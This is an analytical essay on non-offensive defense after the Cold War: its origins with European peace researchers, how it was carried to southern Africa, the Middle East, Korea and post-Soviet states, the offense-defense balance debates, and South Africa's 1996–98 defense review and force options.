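# Non-offensive defense outside Europe after the Cold War: southern Africa, the Middle East, Korea and the post-Soviet states

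## What non-offensive defense is and how it left Europe

Non-offensive defense (NOD) is a way of arming a state so that it can defend its own territory well but has little ability to attack other states. Peace researchers, most of them West German, developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s for the two military blocs that then divided Europe. In the 1990s some of the same people proposed it for southern Africa, the Persian Gulf, Israel and its neighbors, Korea and the states that succeeded the Soviet Union. Most of the rivals in these regions were less evenly matched than Europe's two blocs had been, and it is an open question whether an idea designed for near-equals can work between strong and weak states.

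### The problem behind the idea

A state that fears its neighbor buys more tanks, meaning only to hold its border. The neighbor can't be sure the tanks are only for defense, so it buys tanks too. Both states have now spent money and are less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In the preface to Møller, Däniker and colleagues' *Non-Offensive Defence in the Middle East* (1998), Ioannis Stivachtis follows Nicholas Wheeler and Ken Booth in dividing the dilemma into two problems. A government has to guess what its rival's preparations are for, and then it has to choose a response. Too strong a response makes the government look like an aggressor, and too weak a response may invite attack.

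An arms race is the most familiar result, but Bjørn Møller (1996), in *Common Security and Non-Offensive Defence as Guidelines for Defence Planning*, adds two more. A frightened government may attack first, either because it believes an enemy attack is imminent (pre-emption) or because it expects to be weaker later (preventive war). Great powers also recruit allies to shut each other out of a region, which tends to push the remaining states into the opposing camp.

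In 1982 the Palme Commission, an international panel chaired by Olof Palme of Sweden, proposed a solution it called common security. States have to arm because no world authority exists to protect them, but a state that seeks safety at its rival's expense provokes a reaction that cancels the gain. Each therefore has to take the other's legitimate fears into account. The commission asked states for restraint, partly out of respect for others and partly from a "selfish recognition that security can be attained only by common action."

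Møller, a Danish peace researcher who says he invented the term "non-offensive defence," sees common security as plain prudence. He argues that it needs no altruism or new institutions, only governments that think at least two steps ahead. He also saw a weakness in the argument, which had developed during the nuclear standoff, when neither bloc could hope to win outright. Once that standoff ended, Møller wrote, it was no longer obvious why Russia could not decisively defeat Estonia, or China Vietnam. A great power might well gain security at a small neighbor's expense and keep it. Møller replied that this made one-sided strategies feasible but not better. That is a fair reply, but it gives the stronger state much less reason to hold back than the threat of mutual destruction did.

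### Two definitions

Non-offensive defense (NOD) applies common security to the armed forces. Its best-known definition, quoted by Møller and colleagues, comes from Frank Barnaby and Egbert Boeker, who wrote about Europe in 1988. They said that the size, weapons, training, supply, doctrine and even military-academy textbooks of a state's forces should together make them "capable of a credible defense" without nuclear weapons, "yet incapable of offense." Møller prefers a shorter definition, in which NOD is a military strategy that "maximizes defensive but minimizes offensive military options." The strategy is expressed in a state's posture, which means the whole of its forces, from weapons and bases to training and doctrine.

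Both definitions apply to a state's whole military posture rather than to single weapons. Barnaby and Boeker set a test that a state passes or fails, though Møller admits that no state has ever embodied the idea perfectly. His own definition makes it a matter of degree, so a state can become more or less "NODish". This is more useful for judging real governments, which rarely rebuild an army from scratch, but it also lets almost any government that retires some bombers say it has moved in the right direction. Barnaby and Boeker's definition also rules out nuclear weapons, while Møller's leaves the question open. That difference matters little for South Africa, which had given up its bombs by the mid-1990s, but a great deal for Israel and North Korea.

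Advocates argued that if a state's purchases are unmistakably defensive, a rival that only wants to be safe has no reason to match them, and a rival that arms anyway reveals its intentions. They also expected that the defender could call up its troops early in a crisis, because nobody would mistake the call-up for preparation to attack. Møller thought a change of posture could remove military obstacles once the parties had tired of the conflict and wanted peace. He did not think it could settle a political quarrel, and said so about the Middle East in particular.

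### The setting it came from

The designers of non-offensive defense had NATO in mind, above all West Germany. Two alliances faced each other across a known front line, roughly equal in overall strength, although the East had more tanks. Planners agreed that the attack to fear was an armored invasion through Germany with air support. The two sides could also bargain in the talks on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Their mandate for the talks gave priority to limiting "capabilities for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action," which Møller and colleagues call as good a definition of defensive restructuring as most. The 1990 treaty reduced tanks, armored personnel carriers, artillery, combat aircraft and helicopters, with deeper cuts for the Warsaw Pact.

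The idea's supporters still regard a Soviet decision made before the treaty as their great success. *Beyond pleasant lunches* (Knight, 2026) follows the papers of Lutz Unterseher, an independent defense analyst in Bonn who called his own version "confidence-building defense." In January 1987 an attaché from the Soviet embassy took Unterseher to lunch and asked for his unpublished work. Unterseher correctly suspected that the man worked for the KGB, but decided to let Moscow have the papers anyway. On December 7, 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that the Soviet Union would withdraw 50,000 troops from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, disband six tank divisions and restructure the remaining forces into defensive formations.

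Knight, who is Unterseher's friend and co-author, thinks the papers "likely" shaped the details. The best support for this comes from the historian Matthew Evangelista, who interviewed the Soviet analyst Andrei Kokoshin in 1990 and concluded that Unterseher's work had particularly influenced him. Knight could not find out who in Moscow had asked for the papers, and he found no clear evidence that Kokoshin briefed Gorbachev in person. He also acknowledges that Gorbachev had already decided to cut military spending, which was taking 15 to 25% of Soviet output. The safest conclusion seems to be that the researchers gave a workable plan to a leader who already wanted smaller forces, and that they would have to find such leaders again outside Europe.

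Interest in non-offensive defense soon faded in Europe. The eastern bloc collapsed just as the treaty was concluded, and by 1996 Møller was describing the idea as close to oblivion there.

### Who carried it abroad

As early as 1990, *Nonoffensive Defense*, a volume from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva, had chapters on Korea, the Middle East and Central America. That December, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report on what it called defensive security. A group of governmental experts unanimously approved the United Nations' *Study of Defensive Security Concepts and Policies* in July 1992.

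Thirteen governments then sponsored the UN General Assembly's draft resolution *Study on defensive security concepts and policies* (1992), including Egypt, Iran, Russia, Germany, France and Indonesia. Israel, South Africa, Ukraine and the two Koreas did not sponsor it. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote that December, as part of its *General and complete disarmament* (1992). It took note of the study, called on member states to familiarize themselves with it and asked for wide distribution, none of which required a government to change its forces.

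UNIDIR also brought people from the regions into the discussion. *Confidence-Building in the Middle East* (1994) collects the papers for its April 1994 meeting in Malta, including two by Møller on non-offensive defense, one by Khalil Shikaki on Palestinian security needs and one by Shmuel Limone on the Arab threat as Israelis saw it. Limone wrote again for the institute's 1998 book, as did Gustav Däniker, who drew on Switzerland's own examination of the idea in the 1980s. To its credit, UNIDIR published both although neither endorsed non-offensive defense. Däniker thought it militarily unworkable and, for the Middle East, dangerous. Limone would accept only "less offensive defense," meaning smaller forces at lower readiness and more openness between defense establishments.

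UNIDIR relied on voluntary contributions as well as UN support. For 1994–1995 it listed 21 contributing governments, including South Africa and South Korea, and five foundations, including Ford and MacArthur. These contributions went to an institute with a budget of about $1.7 million and many other projects, so they are poor evidence that any donor favored non-offensive defense.

The Centre for Peace and Conflict Research in Copenhagen had been running a project on non-offensive defense since 1985. Its post-Cold War review, Møller's *Non-offensive Defence For The Twenty-first Century* (1994), has chapters on the Soviet successor states, southern Asia and the Asia-Pacific. In 1993 Møller founded the Global Non-Offensive Defense Network with money from the Ford Foundation. He wanted to "plant" the idea in regions where it might be relevant and to learn from local experts how it would have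 to change. In March 1996 the network held a conference on defensive restructuring in southern Africa.

Møller reported that year that he saw openings for non-offensive defense in the Middle East, southern Africa, East Asia, South Asia and South America. As the founder of a network, he was bound to be hopeful about it, so his caveats deserve more attention than his optimism. In southern Africa, which he thought the most promising region, he found considerable interest in the idea and some support within the African National Congress, but "no widespread awareness of its concrete implications."

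A third group specialized in concrete implications. Carl Conetta and Charles Knight founded the Project on Defense Alternatives in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1991. According to the project's *History*, they had met at a nearby institute where they worked on how NATO could adopt a less offensive posture. The institute's director, Randall Forsberg, was well known for the campaign to freeze American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. Conetta and Knight's German partner was the Study Group on Alternative Security Policy, which Unterseher had organized in 1980. Its members came from nine countries and included serving and retired soldiers, physicists, economists, members of parliament and trade unionists. Knight prefers Unterseher's version of non-offensive defense to its competitors because it covered force structures, weapons and costs.

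They took this detailed approach to other countries. In *confidence building defense*, a list of the Project on Defense Alternatives' publications, the first work on a region outside Europe is a February 1991 study of the Middle East. In 1994 the two groups held seminars in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Belarus, and wrote a 116-page primer for them with 94 charts and tables. They found no suitable host in Ukraine. A report on southern Africa followed in 1996, with an appendix setting out an affordable South African defense for the year 2001. Conetta also had some access to the South African government. His biography on HuffPost's *Carl Conetta* page lists the country's Ministry of Defense among the bodies he worked for as a consulting analyst.

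Little of the known funding was for taking non-offensive defense to new regions. The MacArthur Foundation's *Commonwealth Institute, Project on Defense Alternatives* lists four grants between 1992 and 1998, worth $248,000. Of that, $8,000 paid for a conference on the security needs of Europe's new sovereign states, and the other $240,000 went to work on American military planning, air power and force posture. The project may have had other donors for its regional work.

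The three groups overlapped a good deal. Møller belonged to Unterseher's study group and wrote the main chapter of UNIDIR's 1998 book. Conetta presented a paper at a Copenhagen seminar in February 1995 and published it in the journal Møller edited, *NOD and Conversion*. Proposals for different continents sometimes resemble one another partly because the same few friends and colleagues wrote them. Governments sent experts, gave money to UNIDIR and sponsored a resolution, but they mostly left researchers to design the proposals.

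### Unequal in different ways

Although Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic states lie in Europe, they belong with the cases outside it. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, they became independent states bordering Russia, with no bloc of comparable power behind them. Their borders had nothing to do with the old front line through Germany. In *UN Military Demands and Non-Offensive Defensive Security Humanitarian Intervention and Peace Operations*, Møller (1996) argued that nothing the three Baltic states did for themselves would enable them to withstand a determined Russian attack, whether or not Russia restructured its own forces. Their remaining options were to acquire nuclear weapons, join an alliance or rely on collective security, a promise by many states to act together against an aggressor.

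The imbalance took other forms elsewhere. South Africa had by far the most formidable offensive forces in its region, so a proposal there depended on the strongest state agreeing to restrain itself. The small Arab monarchies of the Persian Gulf were rich but had few people, lay beside Iraq and Iran, and relied on American forces. Israel could outfight its neighbors and had nuclear weapons, but its population was small and an invader would have had only a short distance to cover. North Korea was much poorer than South Korea, but it had artillery within range of Seoul and later built nuclear weapons.

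## How a defensive posture works, and what unequal strength does to it

A government cannot make its army defensive just by buying defensive weapons, because almost every weapon is useful for both attack and defense. An attacker needs anti-tank missiles to hold the ground it has taken, and a defender needs some tanks to drive an invader out. Møller and colleagues point out that the most tank-heavy country in Europe was Switzerland, which has no reputation for aggression. Even a fortified border can help an attack by freeing troops who would otherwise have to guard it.

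Governments have still tried to sort weapons into offensive and defensive kinds. At the League of Nations' World Disarmament Conference in 1932, they proposed bans on "offensive weapons" and tended to pick the types in which their rivals were stronger. The question returned in the late 1980s with the talks on conventional forces in Europe. Biddle (1989), in *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness*, quotes two opposing answers. Jonathan Dean, an arms-control specialist, wanted NATO to cut what he called "outreach weapons," such as tanks, artillery and ground-attack aircraft, and to build up its infantry, obstacles and minefields. General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, thought this misleading, because to defend "you have to have the same abilities that you do to attack." He preferred to judge the Soviet army by how it used and supplied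 its tanks and by what it practiced in exercises.

### Judging the whole posture

Møller is closer to Galvin than to Dean on individual weapons. He calls the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons "utterly meaningless," but thinks an observer can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one.

The mix of units is part of the evidence of whether a force is built to attack or defend. In Europe after 1945, an attacker needed tanks and a defender needed anti-tank weapons, so a Soviet tank army was better suited to attack than a Soviet motorized rifle division. Attackers and defenders both need some of each, but in different proportions. Reach matters too, because an attacker has to travel to the defender's territory. How much reach is threatening depends on geography. Møller puts Israel's strategic depth, the distance from the border to the capital or main population centers, at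 less than 50 kilometers and Russia's at around 1,000, so a force that could threaten Israel might be harmless to Russia.

Supply and training are harder to see in a list of weapons. An army with plenty of tanks but no river-crossing equipment or mobile air defense can't take them far into enemy territory. An army that never practices breaking through a defended line probably doesn't plan to, and would be unlikely to succeed if it tried. A government may publish its war plans, but it can lie about them, so Møller compares the plans with the weapons and exercises. He thinks the West came to believe in the Soviet Union's new defensive doctrine because all three were consistent.

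He illustrates the importance of the mix with scores from the US Army, which in 1974 rated each type of weapon separately for attack and defense. Tanks scored 64 for attack and 55 for defense, and anti-tank weapons scored 27 and 46. Suppose a state replaces 100 tanks with 120 anti-tank weapons. It becomes much less threatening without becoming easier to invade, because its offensive score falls by almost half, from 6,400 to 3,240, while its defensive score barely changes, from 5,500 to 5,520.

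The weights also don't divide weapons neatly into offensive and defensive types. Artillery scored higher for defense (85) than for attack (72), yet a gun still added more to an attack than a tank did. Armed helicopters also scored higher for defense (44) than for attack (33), but the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited both artillery and armed helicopters. The 120 anti-tank weapons in the example still have as much offensive value as about 50 tanks. These scores are one army's judgment at one time, not measurements, and adding them up ignores how weapons work together. For example, 100 tanks attacking without infantry would probably do badly, even with a high total score.

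Some political scientists doubted that anyone could reliably tell offensive forces from defensive ones, even for whole armies. This mattered because Robert Jervis had argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is mildest when defense is stronger than attack and states can recognize a defensive force. According to Biddle, Jack Levy found the idea of an offense-defense balance too vague to be useful because scholars defined it in contradictory ways. Biddle also cites Jonathan Shimshoni's argument that attack and defense are mixed at every level of war. A country defending itself may launch large offensives, and an invader may spend most of a campaign holding ground.

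Levy's objection applies mainly to attempts to decide whether attack or defense had the advantage in a whole historical era. Møller asks a narrower question about particular neighbors at a particular time, and thinks experts can usually agree on the basic criteria. Shimshoni's objection is harder to answer, because it implies that we can't tell from an army's abilities how it will use them. Møller therefore also needs a rule about how far and how early a defender may attack.

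### Ambitions in space and time

He uses two scales to rank what states want their forces to do. On the first, a state's ambitions are more offensive the farther from home it expects to use force. The second concerns timing, and runs from waiting for the attacker's moves to starting a war.

| Level of ambition | What the state would use force for | When it would fight |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly defensive | Its own territory | In response to each of the attacker's moves |
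| Rather defensive | Overseas possessions and citizens abroad | As soon as an attacker reaches the border |
| Moderately offensive | Economic interests abroad, such as oil | First, if it believes an attack is imminent |
| Rather offensive | A buffer zone that includes other states | First, if it expects to be worse off later |
| Strictly offensive | New territory | Whenever it chooses |

A state can rank differently on the two scales. One that wants nothing beyond its own borders may still plan to strike first, because it has no room to retreat or can't sustain a long war. Møller counts pre-emption and preventive war as offensive even when the motive is fear. This makes sense, since a state's bombers threaten its neighbors whatever its motive for buying them.

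Møller would generally stop counterattacks at the international border. A defender may attack as often as it likes on its own soil, and from concealed positions it may start more of the individual fights than the invader does. It must be able to throw the invader out and restore the old border, and it may occasionally chase retreating units across. It should not be able to march on the enemy's capital or force a surrender. Møller leaves punishment to international authorities, which would usually order reparations. He rejects the counter-invasions that a few supporters of non-offensive defense had suggested, because neighbors would see the ability to invade but not that it was reserved for a response.

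Møller relies on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian author of *On War*, for the claim that defense is the stronger form of fighting, but his border rule fits poorly with what Clausewitz meant. As Biddle explains, Clausewitz had in mind a defense that waits and then hits back hard, and he was willing to let a successful counterattack continue into enemy territory. A defender who stops at the border gives up part of that advantage, because the invader can retreat to safety, recover and try again. The sacrifice is small for a weak state, which could not have marched on its neighbor's capital anyway, but larger for a strong state that could have.

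### Building a force that fights best at home

Designers of non-offensive defense tried to make an army's strength depend on fighting in its own country. The West German researcher Horst Afheldt originally proposed one approach, area defense, which spreads small units across the country so that an invader meets resistance everywhere and finds few large targets. Unterseher's Study Group on Alternative Security Policy thought such a defense needed more combat power and added mobile forces, including tanks. It compared the result to a spider and its web. The tanks would rely on the local units for supplies and information, so they could move quickly inside the country but would have little support outside it.

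*On the Threshold of Change* (Conetta, Knight and Unterseher, 1996), a commentary on South Africa's defense review, calls such counterattack forces "tethered". The tether might be the army's dependence on less mobile units, prepared positions, or fixed supply and communication networks. In the defense it describes, the defenders first slow and contain the invasion, then wear it down with small local counterattacks. They try to expel it only once it is much weaker, so they need fewer heavy units than an army that plans an early counteroffensive. The paper names Finland, Sweden and Austria as countries with defenses of this general kind.

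A country with a long border cannot put a thick web everywhere. Members of the study group suggested using strongholds there, with most of the defenders concentrated on the approaches to the capital and other important areas. Fire from the strongholds would steer the invader into ground where mobile units could attack. Conetta and colleagues also allow for rapid-deployment units that can reach a distant part of the border. They would give these units infantry, engineers and anti-tank weapons, but few or no tanks and attack helicopters, to keep them from becoming an invasion force. These limits matter most for large states, because the transport that carries a brigade across a big country can also carry it into a small neighbor.

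Reserves are another way to make a surprise attack difficult. A state can keep most of its soldiers in civilian life, store ammunition apart from weapons or pull its tanks back from the border. The neighbor then gets some warning of an attack, because it can see the tanks returning. But Møller pointed out that in a crisis the state may need to bring its tanks forward to defend itself, which would look like preparation for an invasion. He concluded, contrary to most of the proposals, that it may be safer to keep the most threatening units ready near their battle positions and to put the harmless ones in reserve.

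A purely defensive army is supposed to cost less than an ordinary one. Long-range transport, armor for moving under fire and long-range strike forces are among the most expensive things an army buys, and a pure defender needs much less of them. It also has shorter supply lines, knows the ground and can train where it expects to fight. Møller therefore thinks a state can give up offensive power and become stronger in defense for the same money.

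These designs address only part of what makes an army threatening. Biddle found three explanations of offensive power in the military literature: the share of offensive weapons in a force, the way commanders use the force, and the imbalance in numbers. Non-offensive defense changes the first two. Its supporters played down the third, arguing that evenly matched opponents are still tempted to strike first. That was reasonable in Europe, where the blocs were roughly equal, but numbers may matter most between a strong state and a weak one.

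### How much a ten-to-one advantage changes

Supporters of non-offensive defense call their goal mutual defensive superiority, meaning that each side's defense is stronger than the other side's capacity to attack. A simple inequality shows what this would require of unequal rivals. The inequality and its numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from a published model or describe any real army.

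Call the total strength of two states S_A and S_B. Let f_A and f_B be the share of each state's forces that can attack across the border, and suppose the rest can only defend. Finally, let k be the defender's advantage, so that one unit of defenders can stop k units of attackers. State B is safe if

k·S_B·(1 − f_B) ≥ S_A·f_A

The left side is B's defense and the right side is A's attack. State A is safe if the same condition holds with A and B swapped.

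Suppose the two states are equally strong and choose the same offensive share f, and that k is 3. Each is safe as long as 3(1 − f) is at least f, so up to 75% of each state's forces can be offensive. Equal rivals can therefore keep large offensive forces, and disagree about exactly which units count as offensive, without either being able to conquer the other.

If A is ten times as strong as B, S_A is 10 and S_B is 1. When B gives up all its offensive forces, as non-offensive defense requires, its defense is worth 3, so A's offensive forces must not exceed 30% of its army. If B keeps half its army for attack, A's limit drops to 15%. If A keeps half of its own army for attack, B is unsafe even when wholly defensive, and would need an army two-thirds larger.

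A is in no such danger. If B turned its whole army into an invasion force, A could stop it with about 3% of its own strength, so B's restraint adds almost nothing to A's security. Møller expected states to give up some offensive strength if their rivals gave up more, as NATO did in the 1990 treaty. But when A is ten times as strong as B, B has very little to give up. A would need some other reason to restrain itself, such as saving money or wanting better relations with its neighbors.

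Møller came close to this conclusion. He wrote that very small states with much larger neighbors don't look threatening however they arm, so they don't need to reassure anyone. He still recommended non-offensive defense to them because it was cheaper and more effective. That is a sensible military argument, but it has little to do with the security dilemma, which was the original reason for the idea.

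The inequality probably overstates B's safety because it assumes that A's defensive forces cannot cross the border, whereas the Army's weights gave every weapon some value in attack. In the example, if A could use even a tenth of its 7 units of defensive strength in an invasion, its attack would rise from 3 to 3.7 and B would no longer be safe. Knight and Conetta (2021) acknowledge in *Principles for Building Confidence and Stability into National Defenses and International Security* that forces designed for defense keep considerable offensive power in local fighting, and that this may matter strategically when one side is much more powerful.

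### The dispute over the three-to-one rule

These results depend heavily on k. The value of 3 comes from an old military rule of thumb that an attacker needs more than three times the defender's strength to break through prepared positions. In the 1980s the political scientist John Mearsheimer used it to assess the balance between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. According to The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016), the military analyst Joshua Epstein criticized him for this, citing data on past battles collected by Trevor Dupuy. Mearsheimer questioned the data. Dupuy defended them in the summer of 1989, and the editors of the journal *International Security* then ended the exchange.

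The US Army later adopted a version of the rule, stating in its 2014 manual that defenders have historically had a better than even chance against an attacker about three times as strong. Figures in The Dupuy Institute's *Category War by Numbers*, a collection of posts on battle data, do not support this. Across 672 division-level engagements between 1904 and 1991, attackers won 55% of the time when they had 1 to 1.5 times the defender's numbers, 83% at 2.5 to 3 times, and 69% at 3 to 3.5 times. If k is the ratio above which an attacker is more likely than not to win, it was close to 1.

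That figure is probably too low for a well-prepared defense. Commanders tend to attack when they have some other advantage, such as surprise or better troops. The quality of the armies also varied widely. In the institute's Arab-Israeli cases, attackers with fewer troops than the defender won 76% of the time, but Israel made 16 of those 17 attacks. The American Civil War is a fairer test because the two armies had similar weapons, training and officers. Attackers won 36% of battles when the two sides had roughly equal numbers, and 50% when they outnumbered the defender by a little over two to one. The 50% figure comes from only six battles, so it is weak evidence for a k of about 2.

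A mathematical argument also gives a figure well below 3. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for a battle in which every soldier can see and shoot at every enemy. Under his "square law," a side's fighting power equals the effectiveness of each soldier multiplied by the square of the number of soldiers, so numbers count for more than quality. Biddle calculates that if each defender is three times as effective as each attacker, the attackers need only about 1.7 times the defenders' numbers to win. Two hundred attackers would wipe out 100 such defenders and lose about 100 of their own. Biddle warns that historical tests of the equations have been inconclusive, and that the equations suit small local fights better than whole campaigns.

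The table shows, for several values of k, the largest share of its forces that a state could keep for attack without endangering its rival. In the last two columns, the weaker side is wholly defensive.

| Defender's advantage (k) | Equal rivals choosing the same share | Stronger side at 3:1 | Stronger side at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 10% |
| 1.7 | 63% | 57% | 17% |
| 3 | 75% | 100% | 30% |
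| 5 | 83% | 100% | 50% |

Equal rivals can be wrong about k and still be fairly safe, since each can keep half its forces for attack even if defenders have no advantage. At three to one, the stronger side must give up most of its offensive forces or none of them, depending on k. At ten to one, the stronger side has to limit its offensive forces in every row, and a mistake about k could be fatal for the weaker side. For example, if both governments believe k is 3 and A keeps 30% of its forces for attack, B expects to hold. If k is actually 2, B can stop only 2 units and faces 3.

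A weak state may also have a smaller defender's advantage than its planners hope. Clausewitz thought a defender should often withdraw into the interior, because an invader loses strength as it occupies territory and guards longer supply lines. A state whose capital is near the border can't do that. Biddle also describes Mearsheimer's work on how thinly an army is spread. A small force on a long border may leave weak points, and the attacker can mass its troops against one of them. The attacker might outnumber the defender two to one overall, but by far more at the point of attack.

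### Weapons and allies outside the formula

The inequality covers only forces that must fight through defenders on the ground. Ballistic missiles bypass those defenders, so a weak state that has them can damage a much stronger neighbor's cities whatever the values of k and f. Møller accepts that a posture may be entirely non-offensive even with missiles and aircraft, provided the state has no mobile ground forces to seize territory. This fits his definition, but it might not reassure people within range of the missiles. Conetta and colleagues saw missiles as a likely result of unequal strength. They wrote that states unable to match a neighbor's large offensive army might turn to Scud missiles or chemical weapons, which are of little use in battle but alarm other governments.

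Nuclear weapons can make conquest too dangerous even when it is easy. Møller argues that since any state might have or acquire them, a losing government could always "snatch mutual annihilation from the claws of defeat," so nobody can count on winning a war outright. He thinks that knowing how to build a bomb might be enough to deter an attack, even without finished weapons. This seems doubtful for a weak state, which an invader could overrun before it had built one, and Møller admits there is no evidence either way. A small nuclear arsenal also gives the weaker side something to bargain with, which it lacked in the ten-to-one example.

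A state without such weapons can aim for less than a successful defense. Knight and Conetta suggest that a small state beside a powerful one might settle for inflicting heavy losses on an invader and gaining time for diplomacy or for allies to arrive. Such a state is unsafe by the standard of the inequality, but its neighbor may still decide that an attack isn't worth the losses. How well this works depends largely on whether anyone comes to help.

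An outside protector can close the gap. In the example where A keeps half its army for attack, B would be safe if an ally sent forces two-thirds the size of B's army and they defended as well as B's own troops. But the protector needs long-range transport and enough striking power to retake lost ground, and non-offensive defense tries to limit both. A may also see the protector's troops as a threat and look for allies of its own. For this reason, Møller thought alliances tended to move the security dilemma to a higher level, and he preferred collective security arrangements that included former enemies. Even these would require some members to keep forces capable of attack.

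## South Africa: restraint by the strongest state in a region

South Africa was so much stronger than its neighbors that their restraint could add little to its safety, but in the mid-1990s it had at least two other reasons to limit its own forces. Its new government wanted to spend money on reducing poverty rather than on weapons, and it wanted the trust of neighbors that the apartheid government had attacked. Non-offensive defense influenced official policy more in South Africa than anywhere else outside Europe. The defense department estimated the cost of a purely defensive force but recommended a different one.

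### From "offensive defence" to a defensive constitution

The apartheid government had fought a long war in Angola, and its troops had crossed several borders to attack members of the African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement that later came to power. On a single day in May 1986 they struck Botswana, Zambia and Zimbabwe. According to an account in the Truth Commission Special Report, an online archive about the inquiry into apartheid-era abuses, the government officially denied any aggressive intentions toward the neighbors, but it described its posture as offensive and relied on "pro-active actions" to keep the country safe. This doctrine, known as "offensive defence," would rank as offensive on Møller's scales whatever its motive, because the government used force early and far from home.

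In 1996 Conetta and colleagues ranked the South African military among the world's 20 strongest and judged it more powerful than those of all its neighbors combined. But it was already shrinking. Neethling, a political scientist at South Africa's Military Academy, puts defense spending at 4.6% of GDP in 1989/90 and less than 3% by the mid-1990s.

After the first democratic election, in April 1994, the new government merged the old armed forces with those of the liberation movements to form the South African National Defence Force (SANDF). The interim constitution required the SANDF to be "primarily defensive in the exercise or performance of its powers and functions," a clause that the government's *White Paper on National Defence for the Republic of South Africa* quotes. When Parliament adopted a permanent constitution in May 1996, the government noted that the interim provisions on defense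 would keep the force of law.

Parliament approved the White Paper the same month, with strong support from every party. Its best-known phrase commits the SANDF to "a primarily defensive orientation and posture." This was a small but important step beyond the constitution, which dealt only with what the force did, a promise a government can keep with any weapons. Posture also covers how the force is built, which neighbors can check. According to the White Paper, a non-threatening posture would help build confidence in the region, since the government was no longer, in the words of the opening chapter, "at war with its own people and neighbouring states."

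These ideas were common among the people who advised the new government. According to *SA Defence Transformation and New Security*, they counted poverty and oppression as threats to security and favored postures that "minimise offensive capabilities." Gavin Cawthra, a South African defense scholar, and Møller edited a 1997 volume on the subject, *Defensive Restructuring of the Armed Forces in Southern Africa*. The bookseller's description on AbeBooks (1997) presents defensive restructuring as a way to build trust after apartheid South Africa's "repeated aggressions against neighbouring states." This reason for restraint is political and doesn't depend on the neighbors being strong enough to threaten South Africa.

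### The deleted ban on pre-emption

The White Paper left the design of the force to a Defence Review, which took about two more years. Its working group included legislators, officers, officials, academics, and people from the arms industry and non-governmental organizations. The group held three national conferences and two rounds of regional workshops, all open to the public.

Their draft of October 1996 ruled out pre-emptive strikes. Conetta and colleagues praised this as a "bold declaration" but thought its effect in a crisis would depend on whether South Africa also reduced its means of striking first. A few weeks later, in late October, the Council on Defence, whose members included the defense minister and the chief of the SANDF, removed the ban from the draft. Parliament was due to return to the question in 1997.

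The final text, the South African government's *South African Defence Review 1998* (1998), bases the SANDF's doctrine on the more general rule that international law forbids states to start armed hostilities but allows self-defense against aggression. This leaves open whether South Africa could strike an enemy about to attack, because governments and lawyers disagree about whether self-defense can begin before the enemy attacks. The neighbors had already experienced "pro-active actions," so an explicit ban would probably have meant more to them than another statement of peaceful intentions.

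Other parts of the Review were more concrete. The South African government said it had excluded "manifestly offensive" weapons from its plans and limited the number of others that gave "undue strategic reach." It planned to rely heavily on part-time soldiers, because neighbors would notice if it called them up. Where practical and affordable, it would move mobile and offensive units from the border to bases deep inside the country. It also promised to deter attacks by threatening an enemy's forces rather than its civilians, and to avoid setting off an arms race.

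These are recognizably the methods of non-offensive defense, and they cover the mix of weapons, readiness and location as well as intentions. But the chapter on doctrine sets no numerical limits and doesn't list which weapons count as manifestly offensive. A neighbor could see whether South African tanks moved away from the border, but would find it harder to judge whether the government had kept its promise about strategic reach.

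### Why the planners wanted offensive power

The same chapter that limited offensive weapons also required some, on the grounds that a country with a defensive strategy may still have to attack during a war. The SANDF had to be able to halt an invader, contain it and then "roll back" its gains. For this, "appropriate offensive capabilities will be required at operational level", meaning the level of campaigns, at which the army, navy and air force fight together. South Africa's geography supported the argument. The country is large and has few rivers or mountains to stop an army, so a small force would have to move quickly over long distances.

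Møller and Conetta's group agreed with the planners that a defender must be able to expel an invader, but disagreed about what should happen at the border. The Review called for the ability to drive an enemy from "own or friendly territory." It also suggested that the government might declare exclusion zones during a conflict to make clear when the SANDF would attack. Conetta and colleagues assumed that these zones would lie in a neighboring country. They read the approach as a promise of self-restraint with no physical limit on cross-border offensives. They added that an army able to mount a large offensive across the border at short notice can also strike first, so keeping that ability would undermine a ban on pre-emption even if Parliament restored it.

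The planners' own assessment of threats weakens their argument for the defense of South Africa itself. They rated the probability of an invasion as "extremely low." They thought that for decades no African state or alliance could invade by land without help from a major power, and that an invasion by sea would take a superpower or a coalition. A South African counter-offensive across the border would do little to defeat an enemy of that size. It could most easily defeat South Africa's neighbors, which were in no position to invade.

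Their argument is stronger for the defense of an ally. In one of the Review's scenarios, a major power plans to attack another country in southern Africa and expects South Africa to intervene, so it first strikes South Africa's transport aircraft, ships and mobile ground forces. The planners considered this more likely than an invasion, though still unlikely. A small state facing such an attack might badly want a South African army that could reach it. But the same army could also invade it, so the small state would be relying on South Africa's intentions.

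### The four force options

The chapter on force design in the South African government's *Defence Review* (1998) compares four possible forces, the fourth of which is called "Defensive Operational Concept Force Design." The costs in the table are annual, in millions of 1996 rand, and cover combat units only.

| | Option 1: recommended growth-core | Option 2: long-term vision | Option 3: lower-level demonstration | Option 4: defensive concept |
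|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | R5,010 | R6,014 | R4,084 | R5,912 |
| Army cost | R2,517 | R3,289 | R2,869 | R2,998 |
| Air force cost | R1,725 | R1,941 | R868 | R2,070 |
| Navy cost | R715 | R731 | R309 | R790 |
| Full-time personnel | 22,000 | 36,000 | 26,200 | 27,200 |
| Part-time personnel | 69,400 | 98,000 | 77,900 | 82,000 |
| Fighters | 48 | 48 | 16 | 60 |
| Combat support helicopters | 12 | 12 | 0 | 16 |
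| Transport helicopters | 96 | 96 | 48 | 64 |
| Submarines | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Corvettes | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The defense department preferred Option 2 in the long term but recommended Option 1 because money was short. It called Option 3 unacceptable. It said Option 4 involved "major deviations from present capabilities and doctrine" and needed more study, but that Option 1 would be an acceptable starting point if South Africa later moved toward Option 4. Parliament approved the recommended design in August 1997, according to the Review's final chapter.

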